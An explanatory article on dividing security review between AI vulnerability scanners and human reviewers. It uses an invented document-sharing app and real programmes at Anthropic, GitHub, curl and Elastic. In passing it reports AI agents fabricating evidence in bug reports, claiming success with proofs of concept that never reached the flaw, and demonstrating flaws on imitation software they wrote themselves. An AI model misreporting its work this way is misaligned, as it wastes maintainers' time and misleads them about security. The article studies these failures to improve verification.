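# Dividing security review between AI detection and human judgement

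## The decisions between a finding and a fix

Security review is the work of finding vulnerabilities in software and dealing with them. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do something the software's security rules should prevent, such as reading another customer's files. Companies pay analysts to do this work, while many open-source projects depend on volunteers. Both now also use AI systems, mostly large language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text and code), which can search a code base and list the places that look unsafe.

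A finding is an unconfirmed claim, by a tool or a person, that a particular piece of software has a particular security flaw. Five decisions lie between a finding and a working repair: whether the flaw is real, whether an attacker can exploit it, how severe it is, how soon someone should fix it, and whether the fix is good. Triage, the sorting of findings into those to act on, investigate or close, draws on the earlier decisions. Security teams have to choose which decisions to leave to a machine and which to keep for people, and that choice depends largely on where the information for each decision is found.

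The rest of this section uses an invented example, a free program called Folio that organisations install on their own servers to share documents with clients. When a client asks for a document, Folio takes the file name from the request, adds it to the name of the folder that holds the documents, and sends back whatever file it finds there. An AI scanner reads the code and reports that a client could put "../" in front of the file name. On most systems those characters mean "go up one folder", so the client could leave the document folder and read other files on the server, including the one that holds Folio's database password.

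### Is it real?

Part of the answer is in Folio's code. Another function may strip the dots from the file name before the name reaches the download page, in which case the finding is false. To check, a reviewer traces the request from the browser to the line that opens the file.

Reviewers can't decide the rest from the code. Suppose that only administrators can reach the download page, and that Folio already lets administrators read every file on the server. The missing check is then a bug rather than a vulnerability, because it gives nobody access they didn't already have. The CVE Program, an international effort that catalogues publicly known vulnerabilities, makes the same distinction. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, with a further clause about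 "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy".

An implicit security policy can be hard to pin down. Reviewers can look for it in the product's threat model, which is its makers' account of whom the software trusts, what it trusts them with, and which attacks it should withstand. If the project has never written down a threat model, it exists only in the heads of the maintainers, the people who are responsible for the project, receive reports about it and ship its fixes.

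Whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability can depend entirely on what the product is supposed to do. Under the CVE rules, an attack that needs physical access to a device does not normally count, but it does if the device is supposed to delete its data after several failed logins and the attacker can get round that. Under the same rules, if a supplier decides that a vulnerability exists, the organisations that assign CVE identifiers should agree. They need not accept a supplier's denial, and the person who reported the flaw can dispute it.

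The Folio finding is real because clients can reach the page, they should see only their own documents, and nothing strips the dots. Folio's maintainers, or an organisation with the authority to do so, can now publish a CVE record, the public entry that gives a vulnerability its identifier, so that everyone who runs Folio knows they are discussing the same flaw.

A CVE record is weak evidence that a flaw matters much. Under the CVE rules, the people who assign identifiers should err on the side of assigning one if they still can't decide whether to do so after a reasonable effort. The lack of a record doesn't show that software is safe either, because flaws in software that was never publicly available should not get records. Even a severe flaw in a bank's in-house payment system may therefore have none.

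### Can an attacker exploit it?

Exploitability is whether, and under what conditions, an attacker could use a flaw to cause harm. In Folio's case, the code shows that the attacker needs a client account, but other conditions depend on the system Folio runs on. Many organisations put a separate web server in front of a program like this, and that server may remove the dots from a request before Folio receives it. The operating system may also block Folio from opening the password file. A reviewer can check both by trying the attack on a running test system.

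The usual tool is a proof of concept, an input or program that demonstrates a flaw when run. Here it would be a short script that logs in as an ordinary client and requests the password file. Getting the file back would prove that the flaw exists in that set-up, but failing to get it wouldn't rule the flaw out, since the script may have been a poor attempt.

A proof of concept needs checking too. A script that calls Folio's file-reading function directly, bypassing the login and the web server, will print the password file every time, but it doesn't show what a client can do. At a July forum on AI-enabled discovery held by the CVE Program (2026), attendees listed validating AI-generated proofs of concept among their new tasks, and Erick Galinkin of the chip maker NVIDIA described reports with fabricated evidence. Saeed Abbasi of the security company Qualys raised a different problem, that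 attackers combine flaws. In Folio's case, a seemingly minor flaw that exposes one file on the server would let an attacker use the password in that file to reach everything else if the database accepts outside connections.

### How severe is it?

Severity is how bad the effect of a flaw would be if someone exploited it. The usual measure is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines a set of graded metrics into a score from 0 to 10. In current versions, a score of 0 means no severity, 0.1 to 3.9 is Low, 4.0 to 6.9 is Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is High and 9.0 to 10.0 is Critical.

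An attacker can exploit the Folio flaw over the network with an ordinary account, and it exposes files without changing them. It scores 6.5 (Medium) under CVSS 3.1. If a visitor could reach the download page without an account, it would score 7.5 (High). The rater therefore has to know who can reach that page, which the code around the flaw may not show.

Experienced raters regularly lack the context they need to score a vulnerability. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 18 of them to score ten vulnerabilities and comment on the difficulties. Several metrics depended heavily on context, including the privileges an attacker needs and the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. One participant couldn't rate the privileges because they weren't familiar with the software, and another couldn't tell which data the flaw endangered.

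Someone still has to choose a value. The US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) publishes CVSS scores for known vulnerabilities. According to its *Vulnerability Metrics*, NVD staff assume the worst where a vendor withholds details, and they give a vulnerability published with no details at all a 10.0. A reader who sees only the score can't tell that vulnerability from one that really does give an attacker full control of the machine.

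### How soon should someone fix it?

This decision depends on risk, which is the expected harm to one organisation. Risk depends on severity, the chance of attack, and what the affected system does in that organisation.

Two organisations run the same version of Folio. A museum uses it on its internal network to share press photographs among six staff. The photographs will be public anyway, and nobody outside the building can reach the server. A clinic uses it to send laboratory results to patients. Its server can be reached from the internet, and anyone with an email address can register as a patient. The flaw scores 6.5 in both places, but the clinic should install the fix tonight, while the museum can wait for its next routine update.

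Conversely, a Critical flaw in a feature that the clinic has switched off may be less urgent than this Medium one. NVD states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." CVSS includes environmental metrics that let an organisation adjust a score to its own circumstances, but NVD's staff leave those blank, and only someone who knows the clinic can fill them in.

The organisation that runs the software has most of the information needed for this decision: which servers have Folio installed, who can reach them, what is stored on them, and what an hour of downtime would cost. Information about whether attackers are already using the flaw comes from outside. At the CVE Program's forum, Ray Carney of the security company Tenable listed active exploitation among the things a CVE record leaves out.

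Some of this can arguably be skipped. Chris Nims of the bank Capital One told the same forum that engineers can spend longer working out whether a flaw is exploitable than they would need to repair it. He is probably right for a company that owns its code and releases new versions all the time. But the clinic can't repair Folio by itself in any reasonable time, and each update interrupts a service for patients.

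### Is the fix good?

Folio's maintainers, or an AI system working for them, write a patch that deletes every "../" from the file name. The proof of concept fails when they rerun it, but an attacker can still get past the patch by sending "....//", because deleting the "../" inside that string leaves another "../". A sound fix works out the full path of the file the client requested and refuses anything outside the document folder.

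To judge a patch, a reviewer needs the code and a running system, and has to imagine what an attacker will try next. Under the CVE rules, the insecurity left by an incomplete fix can count as a new vulnerability with its own identifier.

The sound fix can also go wrong. Some organisations keep their documents on a second disk and link to it from Folio's folder, and the strict version blocks all their downloads. It is up to Folio's makers to decide whether a linked disk counts as "inside", and if they never have, no test can show which behaviour is correct. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) points out that an error in the specification passes every check on the program itself. He therefore leaves authority over the specification with people, even where machines do most of the checking.

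There is little evidence from practice on AI-written fixes. Ken Williams of the software and chip company Broadcom told the forum that AI tools can identify a real vulnerability and still recommend a weak fix. Nims reported that about 80% of the AI-generated fixes he discussed needed no human changes, though people still reviewed them. The forum's notes don't record how many fixes that figure covers or how many later proved faulty.

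### What the machine may do

At each of the five decisions a machine can take one of five roles. The clinic's decision about when to install Folio's patch shows the differences:

| Role of the machine | What happens at the clinic |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | An analyst reads the CVE record, looks into the clinic's servers and sets a date. |
| Gathers evidence | A program lists the servers that run Folio, which of them face the internet, and any reported attacks. The analyst sets a date. |
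| Recommends | The program proposes tonight and gives reasons. Nothing happens until the analyst agrees. |
| Decides subject to veto | The program schedules the patch for tonight. It goes in unless the analyst stops it. |
| Decides alone | The program installs the patch and logs that it did so. |

Letting an AI decide subject to an analyst's veto, rather than only recommend, changes what happens when the analyst is busy, asleep or has 200 other messages. An ignored recommendation leaves the server unpatched, whereas the AI's decision takes effect unless the analyst vetoes it.

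People use "human in the loop" for several of these arrangements. Ghanem reserves it for a person who approves each action, puts a person with a veto "on the loop", and calls full autonomy "out of the loop". *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025), which covers the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, attaches human-in-the-loop roles to a scale of five levels. At one of those levels, the AI acts by itself and analysts step in only for exceptions. A vendor who promises a human in the loop could mean that a person approves each action or only handles exceptions, so a buyer should ask what the machine does if nobody answers.

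A team need not give AI the same role in every decision. The early and influential paper *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) covers both which functions to automate and how far to automate each. The distinction matters even within a single decision. Suppose a program discards half of all findings as false and an analyst approves each of the rest. The program alone decided on the discarded half, even though the analyst looked at every finding shown.

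Machines already work in the most independent role under some conditions. The US defence research agency DARPA prohibited human interaction in the final of its 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, and the competing systems found and patched flaws by themselves. The target flaws were synthetic, so the organisers could score the systems against a known set, which Folio's maintainers don't have. *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization* (Ullah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and supports using current systems to gather evidence for decisions about exploitability, severity and urgency, but not to score or rank flaws autonomously. Studies of pure detection and pure repair were outside its main scope, so its conclusion doesn't cover decisions about whether a finding is real or a patch is sound.

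### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Finding flaws became cheap before judging them did. Ghanem gives an average cost of about $152 per task for the systems in the DARPA final. At the CVE Program's forum a year later, Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA said that as discovery gets cheaper, the hard part becomes validating, coordinating and fixing. Attendees who answered the organisers' poll mostly agreed. Some said they were receiving ten times as many reports as before, though a minority had noticed no meaningful change. The summary of their comments describes triage as the main bottleneck. However, the organisers called the poll a beta test, and nearly half of those who answered handle incoming reports, which gives them the most reason to complain.

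The difference in effort makes sense because judging a finding can require information that isn't in the code. A scanner needs little more than Folio's code, which anyone can download. Whoever judges the finding may also need the threat model, a test system and knowledge of the organisations that run Folio. AI helps with some of that work, and attendees mentioned faster reproduction of flaws and faster drafting of CVE records. But while researchers who look for flaws were generally positive about automation, open-source maintainers tended to report little reduction in manual effort.

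A badly written report used to be a fair sign of a bad finding. Attendees at the forum said that obviously careless AI reports are disappearing and that incorrect reports now often look professional, so maintainers have to read and test a report before rejecting it.

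## What AI detection delivers and how much of it is real

### How a model searches code

A large program doesn't fit into a language model's context window, the amount of text the model can work with at once. According to Cloudflare's *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), an AI agent (a model that can open files and run commands by itself) follows one hypothesis at a time and fills its window after covering a very small part of a real code base. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, therefore puts the model inside a harness, ordinary software that splits the search into hundreds of separate investigations and stores the results.

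Cloudflare started with about 450 lines of instructions for auditing a single code base. Three agents read the code and write a description of its architecture. Then one agent for each class of attack tries to break the program. In Folio, the agent assigned to file access would look for places where text from a client ends up in a file name, which would lead it to the "../" finding.

Microsoft's MDASH ("multi-model agentic scanning harness") works in a similar way, with more than 100 specialised agents. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft's MDASH AI System Finds 16 Windows Flaws Fixed in Patch Tuesday* (2026), it starts by building a threat model from the source code. If the software's developers never wrote down a threat model, the one MDASH builds is partly guesswork, and some findings will rest on a wrong guess. Both systems use further agents to challenge the findings before a person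 sees them.

Older scanners mostly match code against fixed patterns. AI tools can do more, according to Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a program for transferring data over the internet with an estimated 30 billion installations. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he writes that the tools can examine code they can't compile, draw on knowledge of the network protocols a program uses, and take the programmers' comments into account. If a comment in Folio said "file name already checked" but no code did the checking, an AI tool could notice the mismatch.

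AI detection produces a list of findings, each with a plausible written argument. How many are real depends partly on the tool and partly on the code it searched.

### Why the same tool can be right 14% or 64% of the time

Suppose a detector catches 80% of the flawed functions in a program and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It scans two programs of 10,000 functions each, one with flaws in 1% of its functions and the other with flaws in 10%.

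| | 1% flawed | 10% flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions | 100 | 1,000 |
| Flawed functions it catches (80%) | 80 | 800 |
| Clean functions it wrongly flags (5%) | 495 | 450 |
| Findings in total | 575 | 1,250 |
| Share of findings that are real | 14% | 64% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. In the first program it has 9,900 clean functions to be wrong about and only 100 flawed ones to be right about, so the false alarms swamp the real findings. In general, if *p* is the share of items that are flawed, *s* the share of flawed items the detector catches and *f* the share of clean items it wrongly flags, then

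share of findings that are real = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

When flaws are rare, reducing false alarms raises the share of alerts that are real much more than catching more flaws does. In the first program, a detector that caught every flaw would raise that share from 14% to only 17%. Halving the false alarms while still catching 80% of flaws would raise it to 24%. To reach 94%, the detector could wrongly flag only about one clean function in 2,000.

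A vendor's accuracy figure from one code base therefore doesn't apply to another. A test set in which half the samples are flawed will make almost any tool look precise. The formula also implies that a larger share of a tool's findings will be false alarms as a project fixes its flaws, because *p* falls while the number of clean functions stays about the same.

AI vulnerability programmes use "true positive rate" to mean the share of reviewed findings that reviewers confirm as real. Statisticians call that precision and use "true positive rate" for the share of flaws that the detector catches, which is 80% in the example. A programme can therefore report a true positive rate of 94% in its own sense and still miss most of the flaws in the code.

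### Anthropic's disclosure figures

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses them to search open-source software and publishes a running count of the results. The models include Claude Mythos Preview, which it at first gave only to selected organisations. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
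| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 (94.2% of those reviewed) |
| Reported to maintainers after the firms' review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without that review | 3,225 |
| Reported to maintainers in all | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has sorted it. Six firms do the outside review. They reproduce the problem, decide whether it is real, rate its severity and write the report for the maintainers. Anthropic calls this human work the step that limits the whole programme.

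About 63% of the reports that reached maintainers had not gone through that review. Some maintainers ask to receive everything unsorted, and Anthropic warns that these direct reports may contain false positives. The 94.2% figure therefore doesn't apply to what a typical maintainer in the programme receives.

"Confirmed" also has a broad meaning. Anthropic counts a finding as a true positive if the firm judges the bug real, even if someone had already reported it. It also counts bugs the maintainers probably won't fix, for example because the bug lies outside the project's threat model or in code an attacker can't normally reach. The administrators-only version of the Folio flaw would be a true positive in these figures without being a vulnerability. Anthropic has a practical reason for counting this way, since it learns the maintainers' opinion only after sending the report. It describes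 the number of patches as a more reliable but slower measure of impact.

The reviewed findings are probably not a random sample of the candidates, because Anthropic gives priority to those of high and critical severity. The firms had reviewed only 17% of the 37,966 candidates, so the share that is real could be anywhere from 16%, if every unreviewed candidate were false, to 99%, if every one were true. Neither extreme is likely, but nothing published narrows the range much. The firms could estimate the share of real ones among the unreviewed candidates to within about five percentage points by reviewing 400 of them drawn at random, which is a sixteenth of the number they have already reviewed.

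The May 2026 figures aren't directly comparable with the November rate, which covers findings of every severity. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported 23,019 candidates, of which the model rated 6,202 as high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of those 6,202 and found 90.6% valid, but they agreed that the severity was high or critical for only 62.4%. The apparent improvement from 90.6% to 94.2% in November may therefore come from better models, a different mix of findings, or both.

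The number of candidate flaws rose by about 65% between May and November, while reports sent without outside review nearly tripled from 1,129. The backlog of unreviewed candidates seems to have grown fastest near the end of that period. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic said on 8 October that it had more than 29,000 candidates and had manually reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November it had added almost 9,000 candidates and, judging by rounded figures, a few hundred reviews.

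Anthropic responded in October by launching OSS Scanner, a service that lets open-source projects request a scan and triage the results themselves. This removes the queue at the outside firms and moves the work to the projects.

### A pilot that did the checking first

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its parent company Microsoft ran a pilot called Codename MDASH. Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the pilot reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects.

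According to a Taiwanese press account, 蕃新聞's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Microsoft security model scanned the code and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked the remaining findings by hand, confirmed that each problem was real and worked out a specific fix before anyone contacted the maintainers. The manual check took about two days per project on average. Even if all seven researchers worked both days on every project, the total would be 84 working days, or less than one for each report they sent.

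By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems, and 14 of those fixes had gone out in a release. A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick, one of the six projects, said that just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour.

Maintainers had fixed 56% of the pilot's reports, compared with 12% of those in Anthropic's programme. Checking by hand and suggesting a fix probably explain part of that gap. But the pilot covered six projects that already received money from a GitHub security fund, while Anthropic's programme covered 680 projects of every kind, many of them short of people. The scanner's accuracy also can't be calculated from the cut from thousands of findings to 99. Some of the discarded findings were duplicates and others may have been real but trivial, so the cut doesn't imply a false alarm rate of 95% or more.

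### What arrived at curl

All the figures so far come from the companies that run the scanners. The best record from a project that receives security reports is curl's. Since 26 October 2026, curl has handled low- and medium-severity reports in its public issue tracker, and Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) invites outsiders to follow and dispute each verdict.

In 2025, curl's problem was fabricated security reports. One that Stenberg showed in his talk describes a fault in a function that doesn't exist, with a made-up debugging session and crash. He blamed the money on offer, which was $500 for a minor flaw and up to $10,000 for a critical one, according to LWN, a news site about free software. Stenberg added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports until people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open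 new accounts the next day. Public shaming worked somewhat better, but not well enough.

He ended the payments in January 2026. The reports that prompted the decision were already better than the invented ones. According to his statement in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* (2026), seven arrived within sixteen hours and some described real bugs, but after a good deal of work the team found no vulnerability in any of them.

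Within months the invented reports had almost disappeared, and a larger number of sound ones replaced them. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg attributes the change to better tools. Ending the bounty may have helped, but other projects that made no such change saw the same shift. More than two dozen of them, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, confirmed the trend to Stenberg, according to Elektroniktidningen's *Nödrop*. According to the same article, curl received about one report a day in early 2026, compared with one every 50 hours in 2025, and the team confirmed 15 to 16% as vulnerabilities and another 30% as bugs. More than half the reports were neither, even though almost none were invented.

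In May, curl received a report from a Claude Mythos Preview scan that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg and his colleagues agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated its severity low. Another was only a bug, and the other three described behaviour that curl's documentation already covers. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. But five findings are a small sample for judging a model, and curl is a hard target. Earlier AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in under a year, so the easy flaws were gone. The base-rate formula predicts a poor yield in code like that.

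The November scan is more informative because it was larger. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that Anthropic's service sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers reached these verdicts:

| curl's verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Only a bug | 36 |
| Not even a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last of these described curl's correct code as the flaw and recommended a change that would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

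By curl's standard, 11% of the 45 findings were vulnerabilities. Under a standard closer to Anthropic's, which is whether the bug is real, 41 of them (91%) would probably pass. That is close to the 94.2% that the outside firms confirmed. Much of the apparent conflict between Anthropic's success rate and the maintainers' complaints therefore arises because the two sides count different things. Anthropic's scanner was good at finding mistakes in curl's code but poor at judging whether an attacker could gain anything from them.

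The comparison has limits. Anthropic had rated 44 of the 45 findings as low severity, whereas its outside firms work mostly on severe ones. Curl had also recently decided to reject more borderline cases, which lowers the 11%. Still, the stricter policy is unlikely to explain all of the difference between this batch, in which 80% of the findings were bugs but not vulnerabilities, and the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in 2026, for which the share was about 43%.

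According to Stenberg, in many of the borderline cases an AI tool tries a strange sequence of curl's many options until something unexpected happens, though no real application would ever use that sequence. The report is technically correct, but if curl publishes a CVE record for it, security teams around the world have to respond and no user becomes safer. Deciding whether anybody would use the options that way requires knowing how people use curl, which can't be learned from the code.

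A scanner with such a low yield can still find serious flaws. In September, Luna Tong of Anthropic used OSS Scanner to find a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on the machine of someone uploading a file to it. The curl project rated the flaw High, one of its worst in a long time, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. A count of findings gives that flaw the same weight as a bug that appears only with an option sequence nobody uses. The May scan had covered the same HTTP/2 code and found no memory errors, so it missed the flaw unless the flaw was introduced in between.

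In his talk, Stenberg says that maintainers need hours to days to assess each report, and longer for better ones. They can dismiss a report about an invented function in minutes, but when a report correctly describes a real bug, they have to work out who could exploit it. Curl refused all vulnerability reports in July 2026 so that its team could rest. Stenberg also quotes Contrast Security's figures for a scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code. The scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings, which would cost about $128,000 to review at half an hour each. Contrast sells security products and chose the half-hour figure itself, but that figure is low compared with the hours to days that Stenberg reports for curl.

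### Duplicate reports

An accurate report is of little use to a maintainer who has already received the same one. Duplicates become more common as tools improve, even if the number of people searching stays the same. Suppose ten researchers search a program independently, and each has a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw. On average they send half a report about it, and about a fifth of such reports are duplicates. If a tool raises each researcher's chance to 50%, the maintainers are almost certain to learn of the flaw, but they receive five reports on average, of which four are duplicates.

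This gets worse when researchers use the same tool. Cloudflare found that different models find different shares of the bugs in the same code, so people who all use one popular model will tend to find the same ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that in May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, called its private security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" for this reason.

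One organisation can produce duplicate findings on its own. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted 1,654 that Anthropic had marked as duplicates of its other findings and 419 that it had withdrawn, together 28% of the ledger. Infosecurity Magazine describes the remaining 5,276 as validated. That overstates what is known about them, because most of the reports had no outside review.

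Many of the duplicates had already reached maintainers. In early October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports directly to projects, but on 2 November it put the total at 3,225. Anthropic explains that it stopped counting many findings that turned out to be duplicates and some that it had withdrawn, but maintainers had already spent time on them.

Garrity asked how the 94.2% accounts for duplicates. Anthropic counts a real bug as a true positive even if someone had already reported it, which partly answers the question. A list of findings can therefore have a high true positive rate but contain much less new information than its length suggests. Comparing tools also requires knowing how many distinct, previously unknown vulnerabilities each one found.

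Duplicate reports are a useful warning, because if several strangers find the same flaw within a week, an attacker with the same tool can find it too. During an embargo, reporters and maintainers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix. In Elektroniktidningen, Willy Tarreau, who maintains the traffic-distribution program HAProxy, calls embargoes pointless for flaws that widely available tools can find, since someone else may publish the same flaw the next day.

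Openness could also reduce the number of duplicates, because researchers can search curl's public tracker for an existing report before sending their own. But curl still keeps reports of high and critical severity private, so researchers will continue to send duplicate reports of serious flaws.

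## Machine checks before a person looks

Maintainers spend much of their time on a report repeating what the reporter did. A machine can do some of that before anyone reads the report. It can run the proof of concept in an isolated system, watch for memory errors while the program runs, or ask a second AI model to look for mistakes in the finding.

### What a machine can confirm

Memory errors are the easiest bugs to confirm by machine. Suppose a C program sets aside 16 bytes for a user's name and then copies 20 bytes into that space. The last four overwrite something else, and an attacker who chooses those bytes may be able to take control of the program. Often nothing visible happens at the time, so developers test a version of the program with a sanitizer, extra code that checks memory accesses and stops the program when one goes out of bounds. No program is supposed to write past the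 space it set aside, so the error confirms the bug even if nobody involved knows what the program is for.

A permission flaw leaves no such trace. Suppose someone reports that one Folio client can download another client's invoice. A script can log in as the first client and confirm that the invoice downloads, but Folio will run normally throughout. The download is a flaw only if the first client wasn't supposed to have access. A person has to decide that, because the two clients might be departments of one company that share their paperwork.

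*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three classes of flaw that each need a different kind of evidence. The first three rows below show those classes, and the last shows the Folio invoice.

| Suspected flaw | Evidence a machine can collect | What somebody must decide first |
|---|---|---|
| Writing outside memory | A crash or sanitizer error | Nothing about this product |
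| Running an attacker's text as a command | An effect of the command, such as a new file | That this user may not run commands |
| Getting past the login | A page that opens without a login | That the page needs a login |
| Reading another client's invoice | The contents of the invoice | Which clients may see which files |

People can make such a decision once and let a machine apply it many times. *Antiproof* (2026) uses sanitizers for memory errors, and for other flaws it adds assertions, lines of code that stop the program when it breaks a stated rule. It also uses "oracles", small programs that each test for one thing an attacker might gain, such as access to any file on the server. An oracle for Folio could put a file with random text outside the document folder and accept only a proof of concept that returns that text. A faulty oracle could confirm every false finding of its kind, so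 the *Antiproof* team has AI agents and people review each oracle.

### When a proof of concept misleads

A success message is weak evidence that a proof of concept exploits the intended flaw. In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write proofs of concept for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java programs. A proof passed the first test if it ran without an error and printed a message that the attack had worked. If the agent was working from a suspected path through the code, the proof also had to reach the end of that path. Of 338 runs, 116 passed. The researchers then traced which code each of these proofs had executed and found that only 65 had reached the vulnerable code, so 44% of the apparent successes had missed the flaw. They could locate each flaw because the developers had since patched it, but a team with a new finding has no patch to compare against.

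Agents may also attack the wrong target. He, Wu and colleagues asked five models to reproduce 30 flaws in the built-in software of internet-connected devices, giving them only the CVE number for each flaw. In 45.3% of the 450 runs, the agent imitated the vulnerable software and demonstrated the flaw on the imitation. This doesn't show that the real software is vulnerable, because the agent wrote the flaw into the imitation. Only 8 of the 150 model-flaw pairings produced a successful attack on the real software. This software is unusually hard to run on an ordinary computer, so agents would probably resort to imitation less often with a program like Folio, which anyone can install. But a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary could mistake an imitation for the real software.

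One remedy is to have a second agent repeat the test. In *AnyPoC* (2026), a checker writes down what it should observe if the bug is real, then copies the proof into a fresh environment and runs it again. In one example, the checker tried several settings and never saw the expected sanitizer error. Rerunning the proof exposes invented output, but the checker must also confirm that the proof attacks the real software rather than an imitation.

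### A second model as challenger

Many findings can't be settled by a test, because the dispute is about what the product is meant to do. A second model can still be used to generate arguments against the first model's findings, as in Microsoft's MDASH. According to InfoQ (2026), Microsoft says that MDASH found 96% of the past vulnerabilities in one Windows component and all of those in another. These figures don't show how many false findings the debate between models removed.

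Models have been poor at rejecting invalid reports. *From Reviewers' Lens* (2025) tested GPT-5, a DeepSeek model and a smaller specialised model against the outcomes of 9,942 public reports from HackerOne. HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities. The models did well on valid reports but often failed to recognise invalid ones, which makes them poorly suited to screening a queue in which most reports are invalid.

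Newer models may do better, but they won't solve the whole problem, because the facts needed to reject a report are often missing from it. For example, someone may correctly report that a server will fetch any web address an administrator enters. Only a person or model with knowledge of the product can recognize that this feature is intended for administrators.

### Elastic's triage system

Elastic, which makes search and security software, tried to supply that knowledge. Its bug bounty programme received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes how the company now has Anthropic's Claude analyse reports before its engineers decide on them. Elastic's system receives only the reports that HackerOne's AI has already recommended for validation. According to HackerOne's *Hai Triage*, that AI filters out duplicates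 and reports outside a programme's scope, under human oversight.

Claude then works through eight stages. The right-hand column shows what they might produce for the invented report about Folio's "../" flaw.

| Stage | What the model works out | Result for Folio |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Summary | What the reporter claims, and about which version | A client can read any file on the server |
| 2. Validity | Whether this is a security problem or intended behaviour | Clients should see only their own documents |
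| 3. Exploitability | Who would attack, and what they would gain beyond the access they have | Any client, who gains the database password |
| 4. Applicability | Whether Elastic still supports the product and version | Current version |
| 5. Severity | A CVSS 3.1 score | 6.5 |
| 6. Reproduction | Whether a machine can test the claim, and on what set-up | Yes, with one server and one client account |
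| 7. Recommendation | Reproduce, accept as theoretical, reject, or ask for more information | Reproduce |
| 8. Self-challenge | Whether the analysis copied the reporter's framing or departs from similar past cases | The reporter wrote "critical", but the score is Medium |

Product knowledge matters most in the second stage, where the model uses rules Elastic wrote about its software. For example, a single request that crashes a server is a valid bug, but flooding the server with thousands of requests is out of scope. About 40% of denial-of-service reports describe floods. The model also receives Elastic's past acceptance rate for each category of report, which ranges from below 10% to above 50%, and requires stronger evidence where the rate is low. Elastic says these rules and acceptance rates improved accuracy more than any other change.

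Claude then does a second review in a separate step. It reads the original report and sets its own CVSS score before seeing the first score. Next, it checks the first analysis for misapplied rules, unrealistic attackers and language copied from the report. It can agree with the analysis, adjust it or disagree. If it disagrees, the system stops and gives an engineer both the analysis and the objections.

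If the first analysis recommended a test and the second review didn't object, the system starts a fresh virtual machine, installs the Elastic products involved and follows the reporter's steps. About half of these tests confirm the finding. The rest often fail to confirm it because the reporter used an old version or because the product was working as it should in the reporter's configuration. Reproduction turns an ambiguous judgement into a yes or no for a crash, as Elastic says it does in general, but in the configuration cases someone still has to know what the product should do.

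An engineer makes the final decision on every report and handles all contact with the reporter. Elastic's system recommends, which is one of the five roles a machine can take.

### What the 85% means

The system agreed with Elastic's engineers on 85% of 764 past reports with known outcomes. Elastic had tuned the system's rules on a sample of 300 reports, where five rounds of corrections raised accuracy from 75% to 84% and precision from 52% to 68%. Precision here presumably means the share of reports the system recommended accepting that the engineers had accepted.

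At 68% precision, about a third of the reports that reach an engineer with a recommendation to accept don't deserve it. That is much better than the original half, but an engineer still can't act on the recommendation without checking it. Elastic publishes no figure for the opposite mistake, turning away a valid report, and the other figures don't pin it down. With 84% accuracy on 300 reports, the system was wrong about 48 of them. How those mistakes divide depends on how many reports it recommended accepting:

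| Out of 300 reports | If it accepts 75 | If it accepts 100 | If it accepts 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly accepted | 51 | 68 | 85 |
| Wrongly accepted | 24 | 32 | 40 |
| Valid reports turned away | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Share of valid reports turned away | 32% | 19% | 9% |

A system that misses 9% of valid reports is very different from one that misses 32%, and both fit the published accuracy and precision.

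The 85% agreement rate should also be compared with a baseline. Elastic's system rejects roughly 70% of reports at the analysis stage. If engineers had also rejected 70% of the 764 reports, a program that rejected every report would have agreed with them 70% of the time.

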